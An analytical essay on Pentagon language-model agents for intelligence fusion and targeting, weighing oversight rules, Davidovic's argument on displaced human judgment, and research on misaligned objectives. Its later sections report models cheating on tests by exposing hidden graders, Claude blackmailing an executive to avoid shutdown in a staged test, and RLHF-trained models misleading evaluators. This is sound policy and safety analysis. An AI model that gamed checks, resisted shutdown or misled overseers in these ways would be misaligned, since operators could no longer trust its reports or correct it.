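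Experts disagree about how reliable the agents will be. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each word fragment it processes, and so will make errors on tasks that need more computation. This limit puts some tasks out of reach, but sorting intelligence reports may not be one of them, since many reports are simple to read and an agent can pass hard calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysis in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

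Staff who read 500 of 10,000 items know they haven't seen the other 9,500. If a system scans all 10,000, a commander may take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is happening, even though people have read only 40 of the items. Agent Network could therefore improve what a command finds but leave it more surprised by what it misses. After Minab, officials said some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, which it did not do.

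### Rules for weapons and for decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in the use of force is Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what the weapon does after someone switches it on. A bill before the U.S. Congress, for example, defines one as a weapon system that can then "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, which would put it outside such definitions.

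The statement is probably accurate in a narrow sense, since a commander chooses from the options on the screen. But an agent that reduces 10,000 items to 40 has already excluded most of what the commander could have chosen. The next section considers whether human approval at the end makes up for that. Under the policy as Allen described it to Lee, a drone that picks its own target needs extra technical and procedural review, but the directive requires no such review for software that decides which targets a commander hears about. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive to decision-support software, make a named individual accountable for each engagement that involves it, and require human-readable records of how the system reached its output.

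The U.S. Congress passed a broader rule in its annual defence authorisation act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and set how long a validation lasts. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system.

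| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | A team to write the framework |
| 1 January 2027 | Organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The finished framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems |

Agent Network supports military operations and connects to sensitive systems, so it would probably count as major once it has 500 users a year, though a smaller trial would not. If the CDAO keeps to its plan, the first targeting agents will be in use at least six months before the assessments are due. The law also puts the head of the CDAO, which leads Agent Network, in charge of the team that writes the framework, so the office will help set the test its own project has to pass. Other parts of the department have seats on the team, which may provide some balance.

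Section 1533 does not specifically require anyone to measure what a system leaves out. The framework could include such a requirement, since the law permits additional elements and requires the level of assessment to match the risk of each use. The new board cannot simply waive the framework, because it is required by statute. An extended Directive 3000.09 would have less protection, since the directive is the department's own policy.

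Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes two provisions on AI in intelligence work. One requires each US intelligence agency to track the efficacy and safety of its AI systems, and the other calls for testing standards based on risk. It is unclear how far either would apply to a project that the CDAO runs with military commands. A House Armed Services Committee draft for 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would capture false alarms and crashes better than missed items, because people can report only the failures they notice.

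The guidance that addresses agents most directly is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Cyber-security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released it at the end of April, eight weeks before the Agent Network announcement. In its statement on the release, the NSA listed goal misalignment and specification gaming among the risks and encouraged defence organisations to adopt the recommended protections. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate illustrated specification gaming with an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

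The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A network that scans intelligence and operational systems for targeting seems unlikely to fit that description. However, the guidance is not binding, and much of it concerns hackers who take over an agent. If Agent Network's agents can read files but not change them, some of those dangers are smaller.

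The agencies also recommend that organisations prioritise containing risk over efficiency until testing methods mature. This is nearly the opposite of Hegseth's ranking in January, and the NSA, which endorsed the recommendation, is part of his department. Either priority may be difficult to enforce across many agents. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and Defense One reported that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

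Army Cyber Command, which uses agents to defend and attack computer networks, has moved more gradually. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work every day and decide task by task what the agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A regional command could start Agent Network in a similar way by having analysts and agents work through the same reports separately for a month. Comparing their findings would then show some of what each had missed.

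## The argument that language-model agents displace human judgment

The Pentagon says that commanders stay in charge of every decision involving Agent Network. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that human approval means little once a language-model agent has prepared the decision. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

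She objects to agents that do the analysis on which a decision to use force depends, but not to all military AI. She thinks human judgment can still reduce the danger from software that recognises objects for one-way attack drones, and that some agents may be compatible with human control.

Davidovic's model for such a system is Lattice, a command platform from the US defence company Anduril. According to Anduril, Lattice connects thousands of sensors and weapons, filters and ranks their data, and can recommend actions such as sending a drone for a closer look. Davidovic concedes that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language-model agent, and that it is unclear how far any military has got with the uses she describes. She still expects them, partly because the Pentagon's January strategy calls for agents in battle management and its Defense Innovation Unit announced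 a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Her argument is therefore about systems that armed forces are likely to build, and she reports no tests of one.

### Four features and the decisions they move

An older fusion system has fixed targets, so a commander could not tell it mid-operation to start looking for a hostage. With a language-model agent, Davidovic suggests, the commander could say, "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one". The agent might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and give a probable answer with its reasons.

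She names four features that make this possible. Each of them, she argues, also moves decisions from people to the system.

*Initiative* means that the agent decides when to collect more data and when to ask a person. An older system would stop and ask at a confidence level set by a person. An agent with a record that tree shade changed a certain vehicle's apparent colour last time might continue at a lower confidence or send a different sensor.

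*Interpretation* lets the agent work with material with no fixed format, such as radio transcripts and patrol reports. In Davidovic's example, a drone feed shows four vehicles, a ground patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request gives a different number of trucks. Older software might average the numbers or discard one, whereas an agent could infer that the mismatch is itself tactically important. But language models are partly random, which makes it harder to establish why the agent chose one reading.

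*Goal-directed planning* means the agent writes its own sub-goals. Given the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might create sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorder these when a new radar track appears. The agent then works from its own restatement of what the commander wanted.

What she calls *dynamic memory* lets past observations alter how the agent treats new ones. Suppose the agent marked an area as low-threat six hours ago. When new radar data arrives, it may raise its assessment because a similar pattern came before an earlier ambush. The agent can therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who cannot easily tell whether it had more information or made a mistake.

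Davidovic says that "normative and epistemic authority" moves from people to software. By normative authority she means the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. By epistemic authority she means the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices, which she acknowledges is not the usual philosophical sense. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that the people who have the authority no longer make many of the choices, which avoids the odd claim that software acquires a right or an obligation.

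Davidovic overstates the loss of initiative. She says that even if developers write explicit code for when to consult a person, a language model would have to interpret it. That is true of an instruction given to the model as text, but not of a check in the ordinary program that runs the model's requests. Such a check can block every request for a drone until a named officer approves it, whatever the model generates. Davidovic recommends components of this kind later in the paper. Human control over interpretation is harder to restore, because no simple check can establish whether the agent has correctly understood which trucks the commander meant.

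### One sentence on its way through an agent

Davidovic's hostage order and convoy reports can form one case. Suppose the drone footage shows four trucks and the fuel request lists six. At each step the goal can diverge from what the commander meant, and each divergence would appear in a different record.

1. **Interpretation.** The agent takes "these trucks" to mean the four on the drone feed, although the commander meant every truck that left the town that morning. It also turns "we think there's a hostage" into a certainty, so its task becomes choosing one truck out of four. The commander's exact words, saved next to the agent's first restatement of the task, would show both changes.

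2. **Sub-goals.** No camera can see through a truck's canvas, so the agent looks for someone in blue, because the last sighting of the hostage mentioned a blue jacket. Blue clothing is now a proxy for the hostage. The record here is the plan, with every later revision and the time it was made. It should include any stored memories that the agent used, since these may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

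3. **Sources.** The agent searches the camera footage and sends a drone for a closer look. It never opens an informant's report that the guards gave the hostage a grey coat. The log of tool requests shows what the agent opened. To find what it ignored, an investigator would have to compare the log with a list of everything it had permission to open.

4. **Conflicts.** Four trucks do not match six. The agent might treat the two missing trucks as a reason to widen the search, as Davidovic imagines, or it might treat the fuel request as out of date and drop it. An investigator would need the original reports and the text in which the agent explained its choice. That text is weak evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what determined its output. A better test would be to run the case again with a newer date on the fuel request and see whether the answer changes.

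5. **Summary.** The commander reads that the hostage is probably in truck three, with a likelihood of 70%, because three cameras detected blue clothing. The summary leaves out the informant's report and the fuel request. A list of the reports that the agent retrieved but did not cite would reveal the second omission but not the first, because the agent never retrieved the informant's report.

The 70% is also conditional on the agent's interpretation in step 1. If there is only a 60% chance that the hostage is in one of the four visible trucks, the chance for truck three is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The other three trucks share 18%. The remaining 40% covers the two missing trucks and the possibility that the hostage isn't in the convoy. If a fifth truck appeared on the road an hour later, the commander would find no warning in the summary against attacking it.

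Some of these errors would be easy to prevent. If the agent had to display its restatement before it began, the commander could correct "the four trucks on the drone feed" in a few seconds. Checking the proxy in step 2 would take longer, since the commander may not know about the grey coat either. Approval at the start would not cover a plan the agent revised halfway through, unless each major revision also needed approval.

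### From displaced decisions to a conclusion about use

Davidovic's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Rules and proposals for military AI require human judgment. At a minimum, someone must be able to cite that judgment as a key part of explaining and justifying what happened.
- Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why a force strikes one target and not another.
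- When language-model agents do this work, initiative and interpretation move from people to the agents.
- Therefore, human judgment in those parts of the process cannot meet the minimum.

The second premise is easy to accept. Officials traced the strike on a school in Minab to an old database entry, although commanders chose the timing and the weapons.

The traced order supports the third premise better for an agent with an open goal and wide permissions than for one that must get its plan approved and can open only three databases. Davidovic recognises that agents vary, but she thinks the risk probably cannot be mitigated for most agents in these roles. She doesn't compare different sets of permissions, so it is unclear how restricted an agent would have to be for her conclusion not to apply.

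The first premise is the most doubtful, partly because of the texts it relies on. A draft by a United Nations group of government experts calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but it is about lethal autonomous weapons. Software that only combines reports may fall outside it, just as decision-support software falls outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The other main text Davidovic uses, from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, suits her argument better because it considers the whole life of an AI system and warns about the erosion of human judgment in decisions to use force. Her case is therefore stronger as a claim about the purpose of these policies than as a claim that using such agents would break a rule.

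Another difficulty is that Davidovic requires human judgment to be "a key part" of the explanation in one place, but only a part of it in another. The weaker requirement is easy to meet, because a commander who ordered the search, believed the answer and sent a rescue team is part of the explanation. The stronger requirement might also rule out much older systems. If the officer called B. described his work with Lavender accurately, his 20-second check explained very little about why a man was on the list.

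Davidovic could reply that human choices still explain much of a classifier's output. Someone chose the labels, the training data and the threshold before use, and an investigator can find out who. An agent makes comparable choices during the task, and may make different ones the next day. This difference makes agents worse than classifiers, but only in degree, and it does not show that approval of a classifier's output was adequate.

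### Design, monitoring and the final decision

Davidovic considers the objection that the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent is enough, since international proposals already count some judgment before deployment as human control. She replies that human intent can become too remote from an outcome to explain it. Sub-goals and memory let the agent change its plan after testing, so the developer's and the commander's intentions may both fail to explain the result. She admits that how remote is too remote is one of the most important questions in the debate.

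Her reply is more convincing for some of the reasons people want human judgment than for others. She lists four: safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Suppose an agent finds the right truck in 95 of 100 test exercises, while an experienced staff finds it in 80. If the exercises resemble the operation, someone who wants human judgment only for safety has a reason to prefer the agent. The results give no such reason to someone who wants a person to answer for each death, because a test score doesn't show why the agent chose a particular truck in a particular case.

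Davidovic takes another possible safeguard, live oversight, more seriously. She accepts that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment, but she doubts that people could follow so much processing as it happens. They would need a second agent to monitor the first, and that agent would also have to interpret what it observed. The human overseers would then be judging whether an agent was performing as expected rather than judging the evidence about a target.

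That seems right for a headquarters that wants a thousand decisions an hour, but it is less convincing for a single important question. In the hostage case, an officer could read the restatement, the plan and the list of unopened reports in perhaps fifteen minutes, without another agent's help. Davidovic says that even oversight after the event would probably need an agentic tool, but she doesn't consider how much a person could learn from a short, well-chosen record.

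The most common answer to worries about military AI is that a person makes the final decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the phrase "human in the loop" appears even in US nuclear policy. The White House bars executive agencies from using AI intended to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The phrase conveys direct involvement, but by itself it doesn't specify what the person must know or how long they must have to think. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats real deliberation as a precondition of human control and warns that the faster decisions language models make possible could leave too little time for it.

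Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone who looked like the suspect was seen in the area and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. She made the final decision and signed the papers, but anyone who wants to know why it went wrong must look at what the officer included and excluded. Davidovic argues that, in the same way, a commander who reasons only over what an agent selected is not exercising judgment in any substantive sense.

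Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that human judgment remained central to targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. It agrees, however, that AI has changed how that judgment works. Both views could be right, because people can carefully debate each target on a list without knowing what the software left off it.

### Human staffs also filter

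An obvious weakness of the analogy is that human staffs also leave things out. Few people would conclude that a commander who relies on a staff briefing exercises no real judgment.

The police officer also seems to have known about the alibi. Withholding it was misconduct or gross carelessness, which is much of what makes the story persuasive. An agent that never opened the informant's report is more like an officer who didn't search the right cupboard. Davidovic's point about explanation still holds in that case, because the search explains the wrongful charge. But the explanation leads to a person's judgment when the staff are human and may not when an agent does the search, and she needs to show why that difference matters.

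One reason is accountability. The officer knows his superiors can punish him, so he has a reason to mention the alibi. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that good staff officers "own" a problem and treat it as if the outcome affected them personally, because soldiers' lives depend on their work. Nobody can discipline an agent the way superiors can discipline an officer. However, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reject the idea that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, since a chain of people always decides to deploy them. The same could be said of an agent, because someone approved it and set its permissions. That person can fairly be held responsible for using an untested agent, but it is harder to hold them responsible for a single unopened report that they had no way to foresee.

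Soldiers also learn to understand each other by studying the same cases and rehearsing missions together. According to War on the Rocks, this gives them tacit knowledge that speeds up communication and decisions. A captain who had rehearsed with the commander might know immediately that "these trucks" included the ones already out of sight. An agent has only its training and the text it is given. That text could include the commander's earlier orders, and an agent that had them might do better than a captain who had just arrived. A unit could test this by giving both the same twenty ambiguous orders and asking the commander which readings were right.

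The commander can also ask a captain why the briefing ignored the fuel request. The captain can describe what he was thinking, and a colleague can dispute it, though the captain's memory may be faulty or self-serving. An agent asked the same question generates a new answer, which may sound plausible without describing what caused its choice. But staff can keep a complete log of the agent's requests and run the hostage case fifty times with small changes to see which ones alter the answer, which they can't do with a captain. An investigator with a week might therefore learn more from the agent, but a commander with two minutes would probably learn more from the captain.

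Davidovic writes that displacement makes human presence ineffectual "in almost any sense and for almost any purpose". That is a fair description of an agent that turns thousands of reports into a ranked list within seconds, with no log anyone has time to open, but it is too strong for an agent with limited permissions, an approved plan and a readable log.

### Building human choices into the system

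Davidovic rejects a ban on language-model agents for data fusion as unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. She would stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it cannot work, because relying on it distracts people from better safeguards. She recommends new testing methods, including tests of people and machines together, and guardrails that no language model has to interpret. She also wants policymakers to limit how remote human judgment can be from an outcome, and to base that limit on why they want human judgment.

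Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University share much of her diagnosis but think careful design can preserve human involvement. In *Losing the Loop*, they define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over its design. They propose compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. Riskier missions would require deeper human involvement.

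A checkpoint helps only if it comes early enough. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, agree that a veto over the final strike is far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They also consider approval of every intermediate step too slow, so they propose building the commander's intent into the software before it runs.

The full essay, in Breaking Defense, sketches this mathematically. It represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, *A(f)*, where the frequency *f* is how quickly something changes. Lasting elements such as the commander's intent have low frequencies, and rapid responses to local events have high ones. A weighting function, *W(f)*, strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and its risks. Applying *W* to *A* gives *S(f)*, the system's actual behaviour. Annett and Giordano call this a measurable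 form of control, but for now it is closer to a metaphor than to a working control system. They don't explain how to measure the frequency of a choice such as ignoring the fuel request, and they describe *S(f)* as realised behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram.

The broader idea is still useful. Before the search for the hostage, a commander could set a rule that the agent must not describe any truck as clear until two kinds of sensor have checked it. People could read that rule and test whether the agent obeyed it. But someone has to translate the commander's intent into such rules, and a mistake in the translation would affect every later run. If a language model does the translation, step 1 of the hostage case still happens, only earlier. A rule about the trucks on the feed would also not cover the two trucks that nobody had seen.

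Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, are less confident that records can make an agent accountable. They use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for unforeseen actions by an AI system that exceed its commander's intent. They argue that tracing an output to its sources is necessary but cannot explain why an action was morally justified. In the hostage case, a perfect log would show why the agent chose truck three, but the commander would still have to justify stopping the truck by force with only a 42% chance of finding the hostage there.

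Hepworth and colleagues start from *mission command*, a doctrine many Western armies profess, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets human subordinates work out how to achieve the result. On this view, an agent that writes its own sub-goals is doing what a good lieutenant does, and constant human control would defeat the purpose of having it. They also point out that an enemy can jam the link to a machine that needs constant supervision. This is a strong reason to give autonomy to a robot at the front, but a weaker one for an agent that reads reports in a headquarters.

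Following earlier work on mission command, they themselves judge that machines can meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. For shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, they answer "yes and no", depending on the context. The comparison with a lieutenant is therefore weakest in understanding what the commander wants, which is also where the hostage search went wrong.

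*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that the present staff system is too slow for a war with China. Jensen and Strohmeyer want smaller staffs in which agents fuse intelligence and draft plans while officers audit the recommendations. Their preferred design, the Adaptive Staff, relies on continuous feedback between people and agents. The fullest version of the report describes three workshops with experienced officers, but the preference for the Adaptive Staff came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which compared three designs against Chinese military campaigns. Language models' opinions are poor evidence that staffs built around language models would work. The Pentagon's AI office, which leads Agent Network, paid for the report, and Strohmeyer works for the vendor Scale AI.

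The advocates accept part of the objection. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for audit trails that show how agents reach their recommendations, and for officers who can take over when networks fail. Jensen warns in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that many users without the right training let a model replace critical thinking. He and Davidovic therefore agree that an inattentive person at the end of the process is a weak safeguard. He thinks better training and feedback can make people attentive, but she thinks even an attentive officer will often be judging evidence that an agent has already selected.

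Wilcox and Metcalf saw a version of this at the US Army War College in July 2025. A wargame team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan, and the plan it produced ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw after about thirty minutes, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The incident is also consistent with both sides of the argument, because the first plan anchored the team's thinking, as Davidovic would expect, but the team had enough time to find the mistake.

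How much time commanders will have is disputed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human review can be both a safeguard and, if an enemy dispenses with it, a disadvantage, though only for a specific class of very fast decisions. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in such systems will bundle decisions together or defer to the software, and so maintain an "illusion of human control". Both arguments fit missile defence better than most intelligence analysis. A convoy, for example, may be on the road for hours, which gives a commander time to ask about any trucks that are unaccounted for.

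## Experiments in which language models pursued the wrong objective

In the hostage search, the agent ended up looking for blue clothing instead of a hostage. That case was invented, but researchers have tested whether real language models pursue stand-ins of this kind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list four ways in which a military decision-support system might do so:

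- It could put targets that are easy to confirm ahead of more valuable ones.
- It could learn to make decisions that fit existing doctrine, then do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.
- It could tell operators what they want to hear, for example by lowering an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission.
- It could keep recommending escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences.

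These experiments used software tasks, factual quizzes, simulated hospital prices and a nuclear wargame, not intelligence work. How far their results apply to intelligence analysis depends on whether the same pressures exist in a military headquarters.

### A score that favours easy leads

Suppose an agent earns one point for every lead that analysts confirm. Easy leads, such as tanks on an open road, take one hour of drone time each, and analysts confirm 90% of them. Hard leads, such as possible pontoon stores under trees, take five hours each, and analysts confirm 30%. The commander, who needs to know about the river, would trade 20 confirmed tanks for one confirmed pontoon store.

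The table shows what the agent can expect from 40 hours of drone time.

| Leads the agent checks | Number checked | Number confirmed | Points per hour | Value per hour, in easy leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hard only | 8 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The score favours easy leads by 15 to 1, although hard leads are the better use of the drone. An agent trained on this score would learn to look for tanks. It would confirm 36 leads with a success rate of 90%, which would look excellent, but the commander would get a quarter less value than the drone could have provided. An Israeli source described a similar incentive in the division that produced targets for Gaza.

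The obvious fix is to award 20 points for a confirmed hard lead. Five hours of work then earns an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, or 1.2 an hour, so the agent's points match the commander's values.

However, the choice of weight matters. Both kinds of lead earn the same number of points per hour when a hard one earns 15 points. At 14 points, the agent scores highest by ignoring hard leads, and at 16 by checking only hard leads. If the unit awards 20 points for a pontoon store that is worth only 10 tanks, the agent spends all its time on hard leads, which yield the equivalent of 0.6 tanks an hour, when the other leads would yield 0.9.

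The new score also gives the agent a reason to mislabel leads. If it can get an easy lead, such as a tank on a road, recorded as hard, it earns 18 points an hour, 15 times what it would earn by working on leads that really are hard. So someone other than the agent has to decide which leads are hard.

Fixed points also don't account for timing or risk. A lead that takes five hours to pursue is worth nothing when the commander's deadline is four hours away. There is also about a 6% chance (0.7 to the power of 8) that all eight hard leads fail, which a commander might find unacceptable. A failed lead earns no points even if it provides useful information, such as that the wood behind the ferry landing is empty.

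A unit could avoid some of these problems by setting how many hours the agent spends on each kind of lead instead of relying on points. With 25 hours on hard leads and 15 on easy ones, the expected value is 43.5, compared with 48 for hard leads alone. If the pontoon stores turn out to be worth only 10 tanks each, the mixed plan yields 28.5, compared with 24 for hard leads alone. The unit gives up some expected value to protect itself against a mistake in the weight it chose.

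### Cheating on software tasks

The clearest recent experiment on specification gaming is a programming evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model often cheated. In some tasks, it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts.

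| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Someone who saw only the highest score would have greatly overestimated the model's abilities.

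For an AI agent that analyzes intelligence, the equivalent of the hidden tests is whatever check decides that a lead is confirmed. If a lead counts as confirmed once a second database contains a matching entry, an agent that can write to that database could add the entry itself. Even an agent with read-only access could cite two reports from the same informant as confirmation.

METR could correct only for the cheating it detected, so any it missed still counts as success. It also thinks the wording of the tasks affects how often models cheat, so a military system might cheat more or less often. METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the bad behaviour was, and said it would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

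Staged tests have also produced behaviour that nobody rewarded. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude, acting as an email agent, threatened to expose an executive's affair to stop him shutting it down. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested showed some tendency to blackmail in similar setups. Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graves thinks the greater risk in intelligence work is that an agent can distort an assessment just by how it chooses and ranks reports.

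### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

Scoring can also train a model to answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers use such benchmarks to compare and improve their models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

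The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points if it answers. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

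At the river, an agent might put a 60% chance on the ferry landing as the crossing point. If the commander thinks that sending the reserve to the wrong place would do three times as much harm as sending it to the right place would do good, the threshold is 75%, and the agent shouldn't name a crossing point. Reporting the 60% would be better still, but the rule doesn't allow for that answer. It covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

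In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive on four models with 4,326 factual questions. Their simple safeguard has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the model with the safeguard scores lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

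Telling the model about the penalty helped too. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did, even without the safeguard. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues tested existing models rather than training new ones under different scoring rules. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that benchmarks reward guessing than that benchmarks caused it. The models, which also included Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have successors. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 work, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

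Even with access to a database, an agent that searches for the bridging company and finds nothing conclusive still has an incentive to guess a location if the scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Deducting points for unconfirmed leads can remove an agent's reason to investigate. Suppose the unit deducts 9 points for every lead that analysts fail to confirm. An easy lead, worth 1 point with a 90% chance of confirmation, then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average. A hard one, worth 20 points with a 30% chance, earns 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 9 = −0.3, so the agent gains nothing by checking either. To avoid this, the unit should penalize the agent for false assertions, not for investigating leads that fail. An agent that searches an unlikely wood for pontoons and reports finding none has made no error, so it should lose no points.

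### Training on approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often train models on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ratings are a proxy for quality, and people can give a persuasive wrong answer a high rating.

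In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a small language model that read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. RLHF training barely changed how often the model was right. But with one of the two reward models, the evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In a similar test with programs, it learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks people tended to use.

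The experiment's design had serious flaws, although it became a standard example of the danger. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reported the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model was not given the stories, so it had no basis for identifying correct answers. The training software also cut the stories so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore improve the language model's arguments but not the correctness of its answers.

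They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas before, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. They did this for only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have been misled less often. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment greatly exaggerated the effect.

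Intelligence work may resemble the flawed version more than the corrected one. An officer who rates an assessment of the enemy's intentions usually can't know yet whether it is correct, and the decisive report may be missing from the agent's files as well. In that case, the officer can reward only how convincing the assessment seems. A unit could reduce the problem by rating assessments only after events had shown whether they were correct, but it would then have far fewer ratings to train on.

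In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about a marketplace, it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). An intelligence summary can overstate its evidence in the same ways. For example, "Engineers are preparing a crossing" is an unverified claim if the reports mention only six trucks with bridge sections.

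Reward models may also discourage the caution that would prevent this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how five reward models score answers that express doubt. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one in only 2% to 38% of cases. One model scored a correct but hedged answer above a confident wrong one only 31% of the time. A correction to that model raised the figure to 78%, so developers can at least partly repair this bias if they look for it.

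### Telling operators what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it partly to reward models' training data, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This may soon matter for finished intelligence. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would "help draft key judgments" within the next couple of years (quoted in Graves).

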